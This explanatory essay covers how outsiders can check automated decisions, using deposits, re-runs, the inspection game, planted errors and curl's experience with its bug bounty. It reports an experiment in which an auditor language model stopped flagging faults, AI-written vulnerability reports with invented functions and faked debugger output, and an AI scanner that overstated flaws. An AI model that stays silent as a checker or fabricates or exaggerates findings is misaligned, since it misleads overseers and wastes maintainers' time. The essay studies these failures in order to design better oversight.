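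The same approach can test whether a contractor trained a model as promised. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a committee repeats randomly chosen parts of the training and checks whether the results match within measured tolerances. This detected every kind of cheating tested and added 14.3% to the computing work. An agency that buys its model could use such a check, though it wouldn't show that the training was suitable for benefits decisions.

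### Making every machine identical

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes differences in results instead of tolerating them. It fixes the type of GPU, the software versions, the order of every sum and the random numbers that a language model uses to choose its words. Across 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs, all the results were identical. Results from an H100 never exactly matched those from an older A100, although the differences were tiny. The system slowed a language model by about 1.8%. Eigen Labs, which sells the system, reported these figures and also found that faulty memory could make results differ.

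Exact matching makes the dispute much simpler, but everyone who checks needs the same type of GPU. A committee re-runs the whole calculation, without bisection, and the operator keeps its deposit if at least two thirds of the members get the same output. TAO lets a challenger use different hardware, but the challenger then relies on the tolerances having been measured properly.

An agency with a small model may not need either method. Alves and colleagues write that ordinary processors can also give identical results, but 10 to 100 times more slowly than GPUs. That is too slow for a large language model, but it hardly matters for a small model that uses a few numbers from an application form.

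### How large the deposit has to be

A deposit deters cheating only if the operator expects to lose more than it gains. Let *S* be the amount it forfeits if caught, *d* the probability of detection and *G* the gain from cheating. The condition is

*d* × *S* > *G*

Yao and colleagues calculate *d* from the share of outputs that somebody checks and the share of cheating that checks miss. If challengers and auditors together check 5% of outputs and miss 0.1% of the cheating in them, *d* is 0.05 × 0.999, or 4.995%. An operator that could save $10 by secretly using a cheaper model must stand to lose more than $10 / 0.04995, or about $200.

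Alves and colleagues assume that an operator who is caught also loses the gain, which lowers the required deposit to about $190. Wrong verdicts raise the required deposit because they make honesty less effective at protecting it. If an honest operator has a 1% chance of losing its deposit by mistake, Yao and colleagues' formula requires about $250. At 4.995%, no deposit is large enough, because honest and dishonest operators lose their deposits equally often.

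The 5% is the least certain number in the calculation. In TAO, it combines random audits funded by users' fees with voluntary challenges from outsiders. If the outsiders stop checking, as the verifier's dilemma predicts, and audits cover only 2% of outputs, the required amount rises from $200 to about $500. A scheme should therefore base its deposits on the audits it can guarantee.

The $10 figure also understates the gain from cheating for an operator that profits from the answer itself. The benefits agency saves $3,000 by wrongly refusing someone, so with 5% of outputs checked, deterring it would take a potential loss of about $60,000 on each refusal. With a 30-day challenge window, about 1,640 refusals are open at any time, so the deposits would total almost $99 million. A single shared deposit of $60,000 would be cheaper, but it wouldn't deter the agency from cheating on a thousand refusals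 at once.

More checking is better than larger deposits. If an outside auditor re-ran every refusal, the deposit would drop to about $3,000 per refusal, or $5 million in total. Re-running the refusals would take very little computing for a small model.

### Why the cleaner would lose

A dispute of this kind would not have helped the cleaner if the agency had used its declared system. Running that system on her recorded data, including the back pay, produces a refusal, so a challenger would find no wrong step and would lose the deposit. Such a dispute can prove that the declared system produced the output from the recorded data, but not that the decision was right.

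This limit is easy to forget when a model makes the kind of decision a judge would. Alves and colleagues recommend their system for insurance claims and for prediction markets, where people bet on future events and someone has to rule on what happened. Re-running the model would show that nobody had swapped it or altered its answer. But if the model misread an insurance policy, every properly done re-run would repeat the mistake.

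The agency could still use a re-run as the first step of an appeal. The judge would run the declared system on the applicant's recorded data and reverse the refusal if the answer changed. The applicant would not have to prove anything. If the answer stayed the same, the judge would then examine her payslips. She shouldn't have to pay a deposit for the re-run, because she can't run the model herself beforehand.

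### Disputes about judgement

Shi and Joo (2025) propose a protocol, *Operator*, that would extend deposits to work that nobody can check just by re-running a program, such as auditing code or choosing a good set of software tools. Whoever does the work puts up a deposit, and anyone can challenge the result with evidence. A reviewer, who also has a deposit at stake, rules on the challenge. Anyone can then challenge the ruling, which sends the dispute to a new reviewer. The process ends when nobody challenges the latest ruling within the allowed time.

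Their main condition is

*B* > *F* / *P*

where *B* is the deposit, *F* is the cost of demonstrating an error and *P* is the estimated probability that there is one. If one refusal in ten is wrong and it costs $100 to check one and prove an error, the deposit has to be more than $1,000. Otherwise challengers lose money on average.

Shi and Joo claim that, under this condition, nobody gains by submitting a wrong result. But they use *P* both for the probability that a result is wrong and for the probability that someone challenges a wrong one, which can be very different. If outsiders challenge only 1% of wrong refusals, an agency with a $1,000 deposit expects to lose $10 on each and still saves $3,000. Shi and Joo accept that challengers may ignore obscure work, and suggest paying some challengers to investigate whether or not they expect a profit.

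They also assume that somebody can detect and demonstrate any error at a finite cost. This holds for the cleaner, who has her payslips, but not when careful reviewers can disagree about the same evidence, for example about whether an applicant made "reasonable efforts" to find work. Shi and Joo would limit their protocol to "tractably falsifiable" tasks and publish standards for ambiguous ones. This is sensible, but the limit excludes many of the disputes in which a judge's opinion matters most.

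When no one can demonstrate whether a decision was correct, further appeals don't necessarily bring a ruling closer to the truth. A reviewer protects her deposit by predicting what the next reviewer will say, whether or not she agrees. If reviewers are evenly split, each new challenge is equally likely to go either way, and the side that can afford more challenges has the advantage. With deposits that start at $1,000 and double each time, the fifth challenge would require $16,000, which few benefit applicants could pay.

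Shi and Joo report no experiments. They expect better AI to make errors easier to find, which is plausible for code but less so for a phrase like "reasonable efforts", where people disagree about the standard. *Refereed Learning* mentions research on debate, in which competing AI agents argue before a weaker human or AI referee. Debate might give a reviewer better arguments, but she would still have to decide between them.

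### Delay and private data

A longer challenge window gives people more time to object but keeps everyone waiting for a final decision. Seven days may be enough for software that checks transactions automatically. An applicant has to open a letter, understand it and find help, so the agency's 30 days are easier to justify. The agency can limit the harm from the delay by paying grants at once and keeping only refusals open to challenge.

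The dispute itself takes more time. If each side has a day to reply in each round, 20 rounds could last 40 days. Software can reply much faster, but a charity working by hand might miss a deadline, which in TAO means losing the round.

Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, try to avoid the wait by running the model in secure hardware. The hardware signs each answer, so a user can provisionally rely on it within a second, while the challenge window is still open. They tested this only in simulations. It suits a chatbot better than a benefits refusal, because a refused applicant has no money while she waits.

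Disputes can also expose private data, because recomputing a decision requires the data behind it. Chan and colleagues warn that ordinary disputes about machine-learning outputs may reveal users' questions and the model's intermediate results. Their design would usually reveal only the disputed intermediate result, but the challenger still needs the original input to discover an error. OVIG does not keep data private during a dispute.

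EigenAI encrypts the input and output and divides the key among several holders. The holders release their parts only to secure hardware running the approved software, so the committee can re-run a case without seeing it. This keeps applicants' data private as long as the hardware is secure, but it hides the evidence an outsider would need to decide which decisions to dispute. An applicant knows what is in her own application and can ask for a re-run. For everyone else, an auditor could choose cases at random and have the hardware re-run them without reading the files.

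## Keeping outsiders checking when errors are rare

A deposit deters an operator only if somebody checks its decisions, and outsiders have less reason to check as the decisions improve. If the benefits agency corrects most of its faults, researchers will find little and may stop looking. The agency can then become careless again without anyone noticing. Theorists call this the *verifier's dilemma*.

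The name "verifier's dilemma", which Luu and colleagues coined in 2015, comes from Ethereum. Its miners competed to add the next block of transactions, and they were supposed to check a competitor's block by rerunning its programs before building on it. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) explains that checking slowed a miner down in this race. A miner could earn more by skipping the check, at the risk of building on an invalid block. In July 2015, Bitcoin split for a time after miners had built on blocks they hadn't checked.

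### When a check pays for itself

Let *c* be the cost of checking one decision, *R* the reward for a confirmed error and *e* the share of decisions that are wrong. A check earns *e* × *R* on average, so it pays only if

*e* × *R* > *c*

or, put another way, if the error rate is above *c*/*R*.

Suppose the agency pays an outsider $500 for each wrong refusal she finds, and checking a file takes $20 worth of her time. Checking is profitable if more than 4% of refusals are wrong. When 10% are wrong, she earns an average of $50 per file before counting her time. If the agency fixes its treatment of back pay and several other faults, and the error rate falls to 1%, she earns an average of only $5 per file and loses $15 once her time is counted.

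In practice, the threshold is usually higher than *c*/*R*. A checker who notices only 80% of the errors in the files she reads needs an error rate of 5% to break even. If four people read the same file and the agency pays only the first to report an error, each can expect a quarter of the reward, which raises the threshold to 16%. The agency can avoid this by assigning each file to one checker. A deposit against false reports also raises the threshold. If the checker wrongly reports one correct file in 20 and loses $100 each time, she needs an error rate of about 5% even if she misses nothing.

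The agency could raise the reward as errors become rarer, but the necessary reward has no upper limit. It has to be $2,000 at an error rate of 1% and $20,000 at 0.1%. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which is about checking how somebody trained a model, makes the general point that for any fixed reward, there is a rate of cheating so low that checking doesn't pay. *How to verify computation with a rational network* assumed that people will do a calculation for the right price, but here that price keeps rising as the operator makes fewer errors.

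### The inspection game

The calculation so far treats the error rate as fixed, but it partly depends on how much the operator chooses to spend on care. Game theorists study this kind of choice in the *inspection game*, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection.

Suppose the agency could avoid every wrong refusal by taking care. It saves $3,000 on each wrong refusal it doesn't prevent, and forfeits $60,000 for each one that a checker proves was wrong. The checker still pays $20 for a check and earns $500 for proving an error.

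The agency and the outside checkers can't settle on fixed choices. If the agency is always careful, nobody checks. The agency then gains by being careless, which brings the checkers back and makes the agency careful again. *It Takes Two* (2024) states the result as a theorem about blockchains: when honest checking costs something, no system of rewards can produce a stable outcome in which the operator is always honest and the checkers always check.

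The game does have an equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone, if both sides vary what they do. Let *x* be the share of refusals on which the agency is careless and *y* the share that outsiders check. The checker is willing to check some files and skip others only if a check earns exactly what it costs:

*x* × $500 = $20, so *x* = 4%

The agency is willing to be careless on some files only if the expected penalty equals the saving:

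*y* × $60,000 = $3,000, so *y* = 5%

In general, *x* = *c*/*R* and *y* = *G*/*F*, where *G* is what the operator gains from an error and *F* is the penalty. The checker's cost and reward therefore determine how careless the operator is, and the operator's gain and penalty determine how much the checker checks. Of the agency's 20,000 refusals, 800 are wrong. Outsiders check 1,000 of the refusals and find 40 errors.

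Suppose a legislator doubles the penalty to $120,000. The agency is now indifferent when outsiders check only 2.5% of refusals. The checker's calculation hasn't changed, so the agency is as careless as before and still gets 800 refusals wrong. But outsiders now check 500 files, half as many as before, and find 20 errors.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this for drivers who may speed and police who may patrol. Police stop patrolling when drivers stop speeding, but he argued that economists had treated the risk of a patrol like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on whether people carry umbrellas. A higher fine may reduce speeding for a while, but the police then notice and patrol less, and drivers start speeding again. Rewards for good behaviour also reduce enforcement in this model and leave the number of offences unchanged. Tsebelis gets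 the same equilibrium even when people simply switch to whatever worked better last time.

If the result holds for automated decisions, an agency's critics should push less for bigger fines and more for checks that are cheaper or better paid. A $1,000 reward cuts the equilibrium share of wrong refusals from 4% to 2%. Even this advice is open to dispute. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, a 2004 paper by the economist Luciano Andreozzi, reaches the opposite conclusion about rewards for police.

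### When a heavier penalty does work

The result depends on checkers deciding each time whether a check is worthwhile. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, recounts an objection by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, who thought it more realistic that the police announce a policy and keep to it even when offences become rare. If the police do this, penalties deter offenders as usual, under the same condition that applies to a deposit.

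Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this case with the roles reversed, so that a benefits agency audits its applicants. One example is the American Supplemental Security Income programme, which requires applicants to have less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency commits in advance to a chance of auditing each kind of claim. They prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can then only help both the agency and social welfare, even if applicants settle on the pattern of lying that is worst for the agency.

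Unlike a crowd of volunteers, an audit office with a fixed budget can commit to checking even when errors are rare. Tsebelis's result is therefore a reason for caution about schemes that rely on bounties alone.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also objected that care is a matter of degree. In the basic game the agency is either careful or careless, but a real agency decides how much to spend on testing. When both sides can choose any level of effort, they can settle on fixed levels, and the penalty then affects how much care the agency takes. Tsebelis replied in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two more models, one of which gave the players more than two options. In both, changing the penalty again affected only the police.

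Franckx analysed a middle case, in which a firm chooses among several levels of spending on, say, pollution control and the inspector can't commit to a policy. If an inspection costs more than it is worth even against the worst offender, nobody inspects and the fine has no effect. In many other cases the firm alternates between two levels. A small change in the fine doesn't affect how often it picks each one, but a large change can affect which two it alternates between. For example, a much heavier penalty might move the benefits agency from alternating between careless and thorough work to alternating between ordinary and thorough work. This would reduce the harm, but the checkers' rewards would still determine how often the agency broke the rules.

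Franckx also assumes that inspectors don't keep the fines. If the checker's reward is a fixed share of the penalty, doubling the penalty doubles her reward. In the agency's case, her reward rises from $500 to $1,000, the share of wrong refusals falls to 2% and the share of files checked falls to 2.5%. Deposit schemes such as TAO avoid the paradox because they give the winning challenger part of the forfeited deposit. This is a strong argument for tying the reward to the penalty.

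Laboratory experiments support only half of Tsebelis's prediction. A 2026 paper on training language models reviews these experiments and reports that inspectors inspected less when punishments were higher, but that offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilt the game using mostly British research on crime, also found that severity may affect offending, though less reliably than crime prevention does.

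The game also models every error as a choice. Most of the agency's errors are probably unintended, like the one about back pay. A penalty can't deter an error nobody knows about, but it can give the agency a reason to pay for more testing.

### Training two language models against each other

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the inspection game to train AI models. As in the agency's example, their formula implies that the checker's payoffs determine how often the other side misbehaves, and the penalty determines how often the checker inspects. They credit the idea to earlier work, including Tsebelis's, and ask what happens when both sides are language models that learn from rewards.

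The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small code-writing model. One copy, the solver, either wrote a program for a task or declined. The other, the auditor, read the program and either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Training lasted 80 rounds. In one version, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards after each round, based on how well the pair did on separate tasks. In two other versions the rewards never changed, and in a fourth the solver trained alone.

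In one version with fixed rewards, the auditor stayed silent about 99.7% of programs when the researchers tested it partway through training. They explain that correct programs had become common, so the auditor had too little incentive to keep looking for errors.

The experiment's own figures cast doubt on that explanation. Errors were still common at the end of training, when about 60% of the solver's answers on the separate tasks were wrong programs. The rewards may explain more. The auditor gained one point for exposing a bug, could lose one for a false alarm and lost two for an unusable test, but lost nothing for not reporting a faulty program. An auditor that often wrote bad tests therefore did best by reporting nothing, however many bugs there were. The experiment shows that checking can collapse under rewards that look reasonable, but it is weaker evidence that rare errors cause the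 collapse.

With changing rewards, the share of answers that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, which is 52% lower than the best alternative's 59.8%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, 56.8% of the changing-reward version's answers were wrong programs, compared with 84% for the simpler of the two fixed-reward versions.

Much of this improvement came from a solver that learned to decline tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer the tasks it had declined, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all tasks, so it had mostly declined tasks it would have failed. But it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems in total than the version with simple fixed rewards. They ran each version only once. Programs are also unusually easy to check because a computer can run them.

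The rewards that failed when kept constant were among the controller's eight options, and they finished third in its ratings, almost level with the best. Changing the rewards during training therefore seems to have mattered more than finding a better set. A benefits agency could similarly review its bounty every few months, using the latest error rate and the number of files people are checking.

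### Planted errors

A scheme can keep checking worthwhile by planting errors of its own. If 1% of refusals are really wrong and an auditor plants errors in another 3%, a checker finds an error in 4% of them and breaks even again. A thousand checks then turn up 40 errors, for which the agency pays $20,000. Ten of them are real, so each real error costs $2,000 to find, less than the $3,000 of harm it does.

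| Refusals really wrong | Average reward per check without planting | Planted errors needed | Reward cost per real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | None | $500 |
| 4% | $20 | None | $500 |
| 2% | $10 | 2% | $1,000 |
| 1% | $5 | 3% | $2,000 |
| 0.5% | $2.50 | 3.5% | $4,000 |

When fewer than about 0.67% of refusals are wrong, finding an error costs more than the $3,000 it restores. Checking may still be worth the money, because it discourages carelessness and one error can reveal a fault that affects hundreds of people.

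Planting errors doesn't make real ones cheaper to find. If the agency instead raised the reward to $2,000 and planted nothing, 1,000 checks would still cost $20,000 on average. But someone who read 100 files would then have a 37% chance of earning nothing, compared with under 2% with planted errors and a $500 reward. Planting also keeps people checking when nobody knows the real error rate. If the auditor plants errors in 4% of files, checking pays even if the agency no longer makes any errors.

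Planted errors solve the central problem of the inspection game. Agarwal and colleagues show that full care and constant checking can be a stable outcome if accidental errors are common enough for the reward on offer. Planting errors gives checkers more to find, so they keep working even when the agency is careful, and the threat of a penalty stays real. Agarwal and colleagues also cite the economist David Rahman, who showed in 2012 that deliberately induced violations can keep a monitor honest when monitoring is costly and nobody else can see what she finds.

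The agency can plant an error in a copy of a file that goes only to checkers, for example by changing the income figure in a correctly decided case. Truebit plants errors by forcing wrong answers, but the agency can't do that because it would have to refuse someone who qualifies.

Planted errors also measure how well people check. Suppose checkers find 24 of the 30 planted errors (80%) and eight real ones. This suggests that the refusals contain about ten real errors. With 30 planted errors, though, the true detection rate could be from about 63% to 90%. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, which is often false. An auditor can plant only the kinds of error she has thought of, so she couldn't have planted the back-pay fault before anyone knew about it. Checkers who learn what planted errors look like may also stop looking for anything else.

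*It Takes Two* similarly concludes that, for blockchains, planted errors work well against lazy checkers as long as the expected reward for finding them covers the cost of checking.

Airports use the same method. Software projects images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then tells the screener whether she missed one. This addresses attention as well as motivation, since people in laboratory visual search experiments missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. But a high score on projected images doesn't prove that screeners find more real weapons, because nobody knows how many real weapons passed through. Screeners are also paid, so their results are weak evidence of whether planted errors would attract unpaid outsiders.

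### Random audits and retainers

Yao and colleagues fund TAO's random audits from customers' fees, so the audits provide a minimum level of checking even if checking becomes unprofitable for volunteers and they leave. The volunteers add protection without raising the fees, because they pay their own costs and earn a reward only if they win a challenge.

The agency could pay an auditor $20 a file to check 1,000 random refusals. This costs $20,000 and finds ten real errors, just as planting errors does. It also reveals the error rate, which the agency needs to set its bounty. But like any inspector, the auditor sees only what is in the file.

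An audit can also cover the checkers. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every answer that a checker flags, along with a random share of the answers it passes. Neither side knows in advance which answers the judge will see, and both can lose points for a mistake that the judge discovers. A checker that never flags anything can therefore still be caught missing errors. Estimating the overall error rate requires weighting the judge's results. If the judge rereads 5% of the answers that checkers passed, each error found there counts as 20.

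Rereading a sample of files is a poor way to catch a lazy checker when errors are rare. Suppose she passes 1,000 files without opening them and an auditor rereads 50. If the error rate is 1%, there is a 61% chance that those 50 contain no errors and she looks diligent. If the 1,000 files include 30 planted errors, she misses all of them, and the auditor can tell that she isn't checking without rereading any files.

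A retainer pays people for their time whether or not they find an error. TAO does something similar by paying the committee members who carry out its audits a fee when they rule that a result is correct. The benefits agency could pay an advice charity $20,000 a year to check 1,000 files. With a steady income, the charity could train someone to do the checking, which is hard to justify if the money depends on happening to find errors. However, the charity would earn the same if it didn't read the files. To address this, the agency could plant errors in the files and renew the contract only if the charity finds, say, 70% of them.

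### Proof that a checker did the work

When checking means re-running a model, a checker can prove that she did it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, propose a method for networks of computers that run language models for one another:

1. Each checker re-runs the model and publishes a fingerprint of her intermediate results.
2. A random draw then selects a few of those results.
3. She reveals the selected results, with proof that they belong to the fingerprint.
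4. If she approved the output but her results differ from the operator's by more than ordinary rounding, she loses part of her deposit.

A checker who approved the output without running the model would have no results to reveal, and she couldn't copy another checker's because all checkers publish fingerprints of their results before any are revealed. The network also gives checking and ordinary work the same format, so computer operators can't tell which one their machines are doing and put effort into only one.

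People can do something similar on paper. The agency could ask each checker to work out an applicant's monthly income from the documents before showing her the figure in the file. An auditor would then compare a sample of the checkers' figures with her own.

Such proof shows that a checker repeated the calculation, but a re-run can't reveal errors like the one in the cleaner's case.

A scheme can also use *peer prediction*, which pays checkers according to how their reports compare with one another's. Paying only for agreement would fail when errors are rare, because two checkers who mark every file "correct" without reading it always agree, and at an error rate of 1% they are right 99% of the time. *It Takes Two* looks for a better rule and describes two difficulties. When cheating is very rare, nobody can estimate its rate well, so scoring rules that depend on the estimate become unreliable.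 One existing method also gives full marks to a checker who reports every honest result as dishonest and every dishonest one as honest.

### What cheaper checking changes

AI tools lower *c*, and with it the error rate at which checking stops. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking a language model's answer costs about 1% as much as producing it, though the exact share depends on the lengths of the question and the answer. Checking costs less because a model has to produce its answer one piece at a time, while a checker can process all the pieces at once. Cutting the cost of checking a hundredfold cuts the break-even error rate by the same factor, so a scheme that needed errors in 4% of outputs would need them in only 0.04%.

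Refusal letters and payslips are harder to check than a calculation, so the benefits agency should expect a smaller gain. Suppose an AI tool reads each file for $1 and flags 80% of wrong refusals and 5% of correct ones. A person then checks only the flagged files, at $20 each. If 1% of refusals are wrong, the tool flags about 58 of 1,000 files, including eight wrong refusals. The total cost is about $2,150, or $269 per error found, compared with $2,000 per error when people read every file. With a reward of $500 per error, the error rate at which checking breaks even falls from 4% to about 0.5%.

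According to the inspection game, this should also make the agency more careful, because the equilibrium share of wrong refusals equals the checkers' break-even rate. Wrong refusals would fall from 800 a year to about 100. A heavier penalty alone wouldn't achieve that. However, the same tools make false reports easy to write, and the agency has to pay someone to read them.

The agency can also run the tool itself before sending out refusals. If it corrects the errors the tool finds, outsiders with the same tool will find almost nothing. At an initial error rate of 1%, two wrong refusals in every 1,000 would remain, neither detectable by the tool. A person reading files at $20 each would spend $10,000, on average, for every error she found. Outsiders would then be useful mainly for providing information the tool lacks, such as the cleaner's payslips for February and April.

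## Keeping out false and careless challenges

Careless reports written with AI overwhelmed the bounty at curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, has published figures about the bounty for years. In *The pressure*, he puts the number of installed copies of curl at perhaps 30 billion.

### curl's bounty, 2019 to 2026

In April 2019, curl began paying for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. By the time the bounty closed, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, an average of about $1,150 each.

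Most reports to curl were wrong even in the good years. Of the first 415, 64 (15%) described real vulnerabilities, 77 described ordinary bugs or something similar, and the other 66% described neither. A low rate of valid reports is not unusual for a bounty. The security company Sophos reports in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that it has paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions (19%). At first, Stenberg could usually recognise and reject curl's bad reports quickly.

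AI made false reports take longer to reject. In May 2025, somebody reported an attack on curl with a demonstration and the output of a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it crashes. The function named in the report didn't exist, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it. That year the confirmation rate fell below 5%, so the small group who maintain the code had to read at least 20 reports for each real vulnerability, instead of six or seven.

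Brockmeier lists what they tried first. They made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. They banned offenders, but those people could open a new account the next day. They also ridiculed bad reports in public, which helped a little. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) reports that one person they exposed said it had ruined their professional life. After a long discussion with this person, Stenberg concluded that many such reporters are ordinary people misled by AI.

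In January 2026, the curl project received seven reports within 16 hours, bringing its total for the year to 20. None identified a vulnerability, though some identified real bugs. The maintainers ended the bounty on 31 January. According to their new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems.

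### After the money stopped

| Period | Reward | Number of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Fell | Not published |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

When the maintainers dropped the reward, they also moved their reporting system from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts curl's code. Twelve days later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week, February 12, 2026* that submissions had fallen but that it was too early to say why. The maintainers had already received false AI reports through the new system, along with a correct, unpaid report of a mistake that had been in the code for over two decades.

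GitHub turned out to be a poor fit, partly because it gave the maintainers no way to publish rejected reports or label the AI-written ones. They returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still offering no rewards, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again*.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that the false AI reports were no longer a problem, although almost every reporter now used AI. The confirmation rate had returned to its old level, and the number of reports had doubled.

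The reward, the reporting platform and the AI models all changed within a few weeks, but the timing suggests that the models mattered most. False reports kept coming in February, after the bounty had ended, and the quality rose in March, although the rules on rewards hadn't changed. Stenberg gives better tools as the main reason in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Maintainers of other projects, including glibc, Vim and Node.js, described the same change, and many of the projects that saw it don't use HackerOne.

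The reward doesn't fully explain the flood of reports in 2025 either. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volume had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the same four quarters. A member of Stenberg's audience said that reports to a project that had never paid a bounty had risen by 600%. Stenberg suspects that money was a big part of curl's trouble, but he doesn't know why curl fared worse than the others. A platform that hosts hundreds of programmes could test how much rewards matter by suspending them in a random half of the programmes willing to take part.

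### True reports that nobody has time to fix

In *The pressure*, written before the middle of 2026, Stenberg reported more than one submission a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Better reports also take longer to assess. His October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), give the time needed as hours to days per issue.

The maintainers closed the channel for all of July. They know of nothing that went wrong that month, and they came back rested. But the reports resumed, and by October they were preparing a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). From 26 October they asked people to report minor flaws in public, so that others could help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw (2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

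The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies pay for and HackerOne runs, stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts*, and had financed curl's rewards for years. The fund pays only after a project has confirmed a flaw, fixed it and published a notice, so projects screen out false reports before anyone can claim. HackerOne (2026) attributed the pause to AI helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, rather than to false reports. The fund had been spending 80% of its rewards on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them.

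The queue of reports at Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, grew by more than 334% over three weeks in March. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that most of the reports were false or of low quality. Bugcrowd traced them to novices using AI, automated systems that send reports in bulk, and security firms training their own AI. These firms appeared to be sending thin reports from several accounts and using Bugcrowd's verdicts to teach a model which findings are valid. Cutting the reward wouldn't stop them, because they wanted the verdicts.

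Google followed on 1 October 2026, when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and still pays people who improve the security of its open-source projects. The pause does not cover reports about the supply chain, meaning how the software is built and distributed, according to *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

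Three weeks later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that false reports had practically disappeared from curl since the spring. Google was still paying for reports and curl wasn't, so the contrast fits the theory that money attracts careless reporters. But Google and curl may also be counting different things. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, wrote that Google had complained in March about low-impact reports as well as invented ones. A report can describe a real bug that doesn't qualify as a vulnerability.

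The newest figures from curl show how large that category can be. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, an AI service that curl had asked to examine its code, reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the maintainers confirmed five, or 11%. Another 36 were real bugs that didn't threaten anyone's security, three weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. In all, 91% of the reports pointed to something that needed fixing. There was no reward, so money can't explain the exaggeration. curl had also become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability, which makes the 11% hard to compare with the 15–16% of April.

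A benefits agency has to know whether the challenges flooding in are mostly right or mostly wrong. If 3,000 people challenge their refusals in a month and 100 are right, it needs a way to discourage careless challenges. If 1,800 are right, discouraging challenges would leave people without money they are owed, and the agency should look for the fault that produced so many wrong refusals. It also can't close submissions for July, as curl did, unless it extends every challenge deadline and pays applicants while they wait.

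### When a careless report pays

Let *p* be the chance that the judge confirms a report, *R* the reward, *c* the cost of preparing the report and *D* a deposit that the reporter loses if the judge rejects it. Sending the report pays on average if

*p* × *R* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *D*

Suppose somebody asks an AI to find a flaw in curl and submits the report without reading it. The report costs $1 to produce and has a 1% chance of being right. At curl's average reward of $1,150, it earns $11.50 on average, a profit of $10.50. A person who sends 1,000 of these reports can expect to make $10,500, and the maintainers have to read all 1,000 to find about ten vulnerabilities.

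A deposit of *D* dollars makes careless reports unprofitable once 0.99 × *D* exceeds $10.50, so about $11 is enough. A careful researcher who spends $400 on a report with a 60% chance of success gains $290 on average without the deposit. With it, she loses $11 four times in ten, which lowers her average gain by $4.40, to about $286.

A report breaks even when its chance of success is (*c* + *D*) / (*R* + *D*), where *c* is the cost of the report, *D* is the deposit and *R* is the reward. For a report that costs $1, this chance is about 0.09% with no deposit, 1% with an $11 deposit and 8% with a $100 deposit. Even with the $100 deposit, the careful researcher gains $250.

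These results depend on what reporters believe about their own chances. Stenberg thinks people label every flaw critical because they dream of the $10,000 reward. Someone who sees a 1% chance of winning it will report a flaw if the deposit is below $100, while someone who trusts the AI and puts the chance at 50% would pay a deposit of over $1,000 for an ordinary $1,150 reward. A small deposit therefore stops people who know they are gambling, but misled beginners will stop only after losing it a few times.

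An $11 deposit also wouldn't cover the cost of reviewing a challenge. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with about 9 cents to produce each one. The figures are one company's illustration, but they suggest basing the deposit on the cost of review if the scheme is meant to recover that cost from people who submit false or careless challenges.

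### Deposits and their drawbacks

People often suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. Stenberg refused, though he didn't rule it out for later. Collecting money from many countries is complicated, disputed payments and complaints make more work, and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. A refundable deposit wouldn't penalize people whose reports are right, but every successful report would then require a refund. Curl never tried either, so the argument for deposits here is based on the calculation rather than experience.

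A benefits agency whose challengers all live in one country should have less paperwork. An advice charity could deposit $500 with an outside body and have $36 deducted for each careless bounty claim, instead of paying separately each time.

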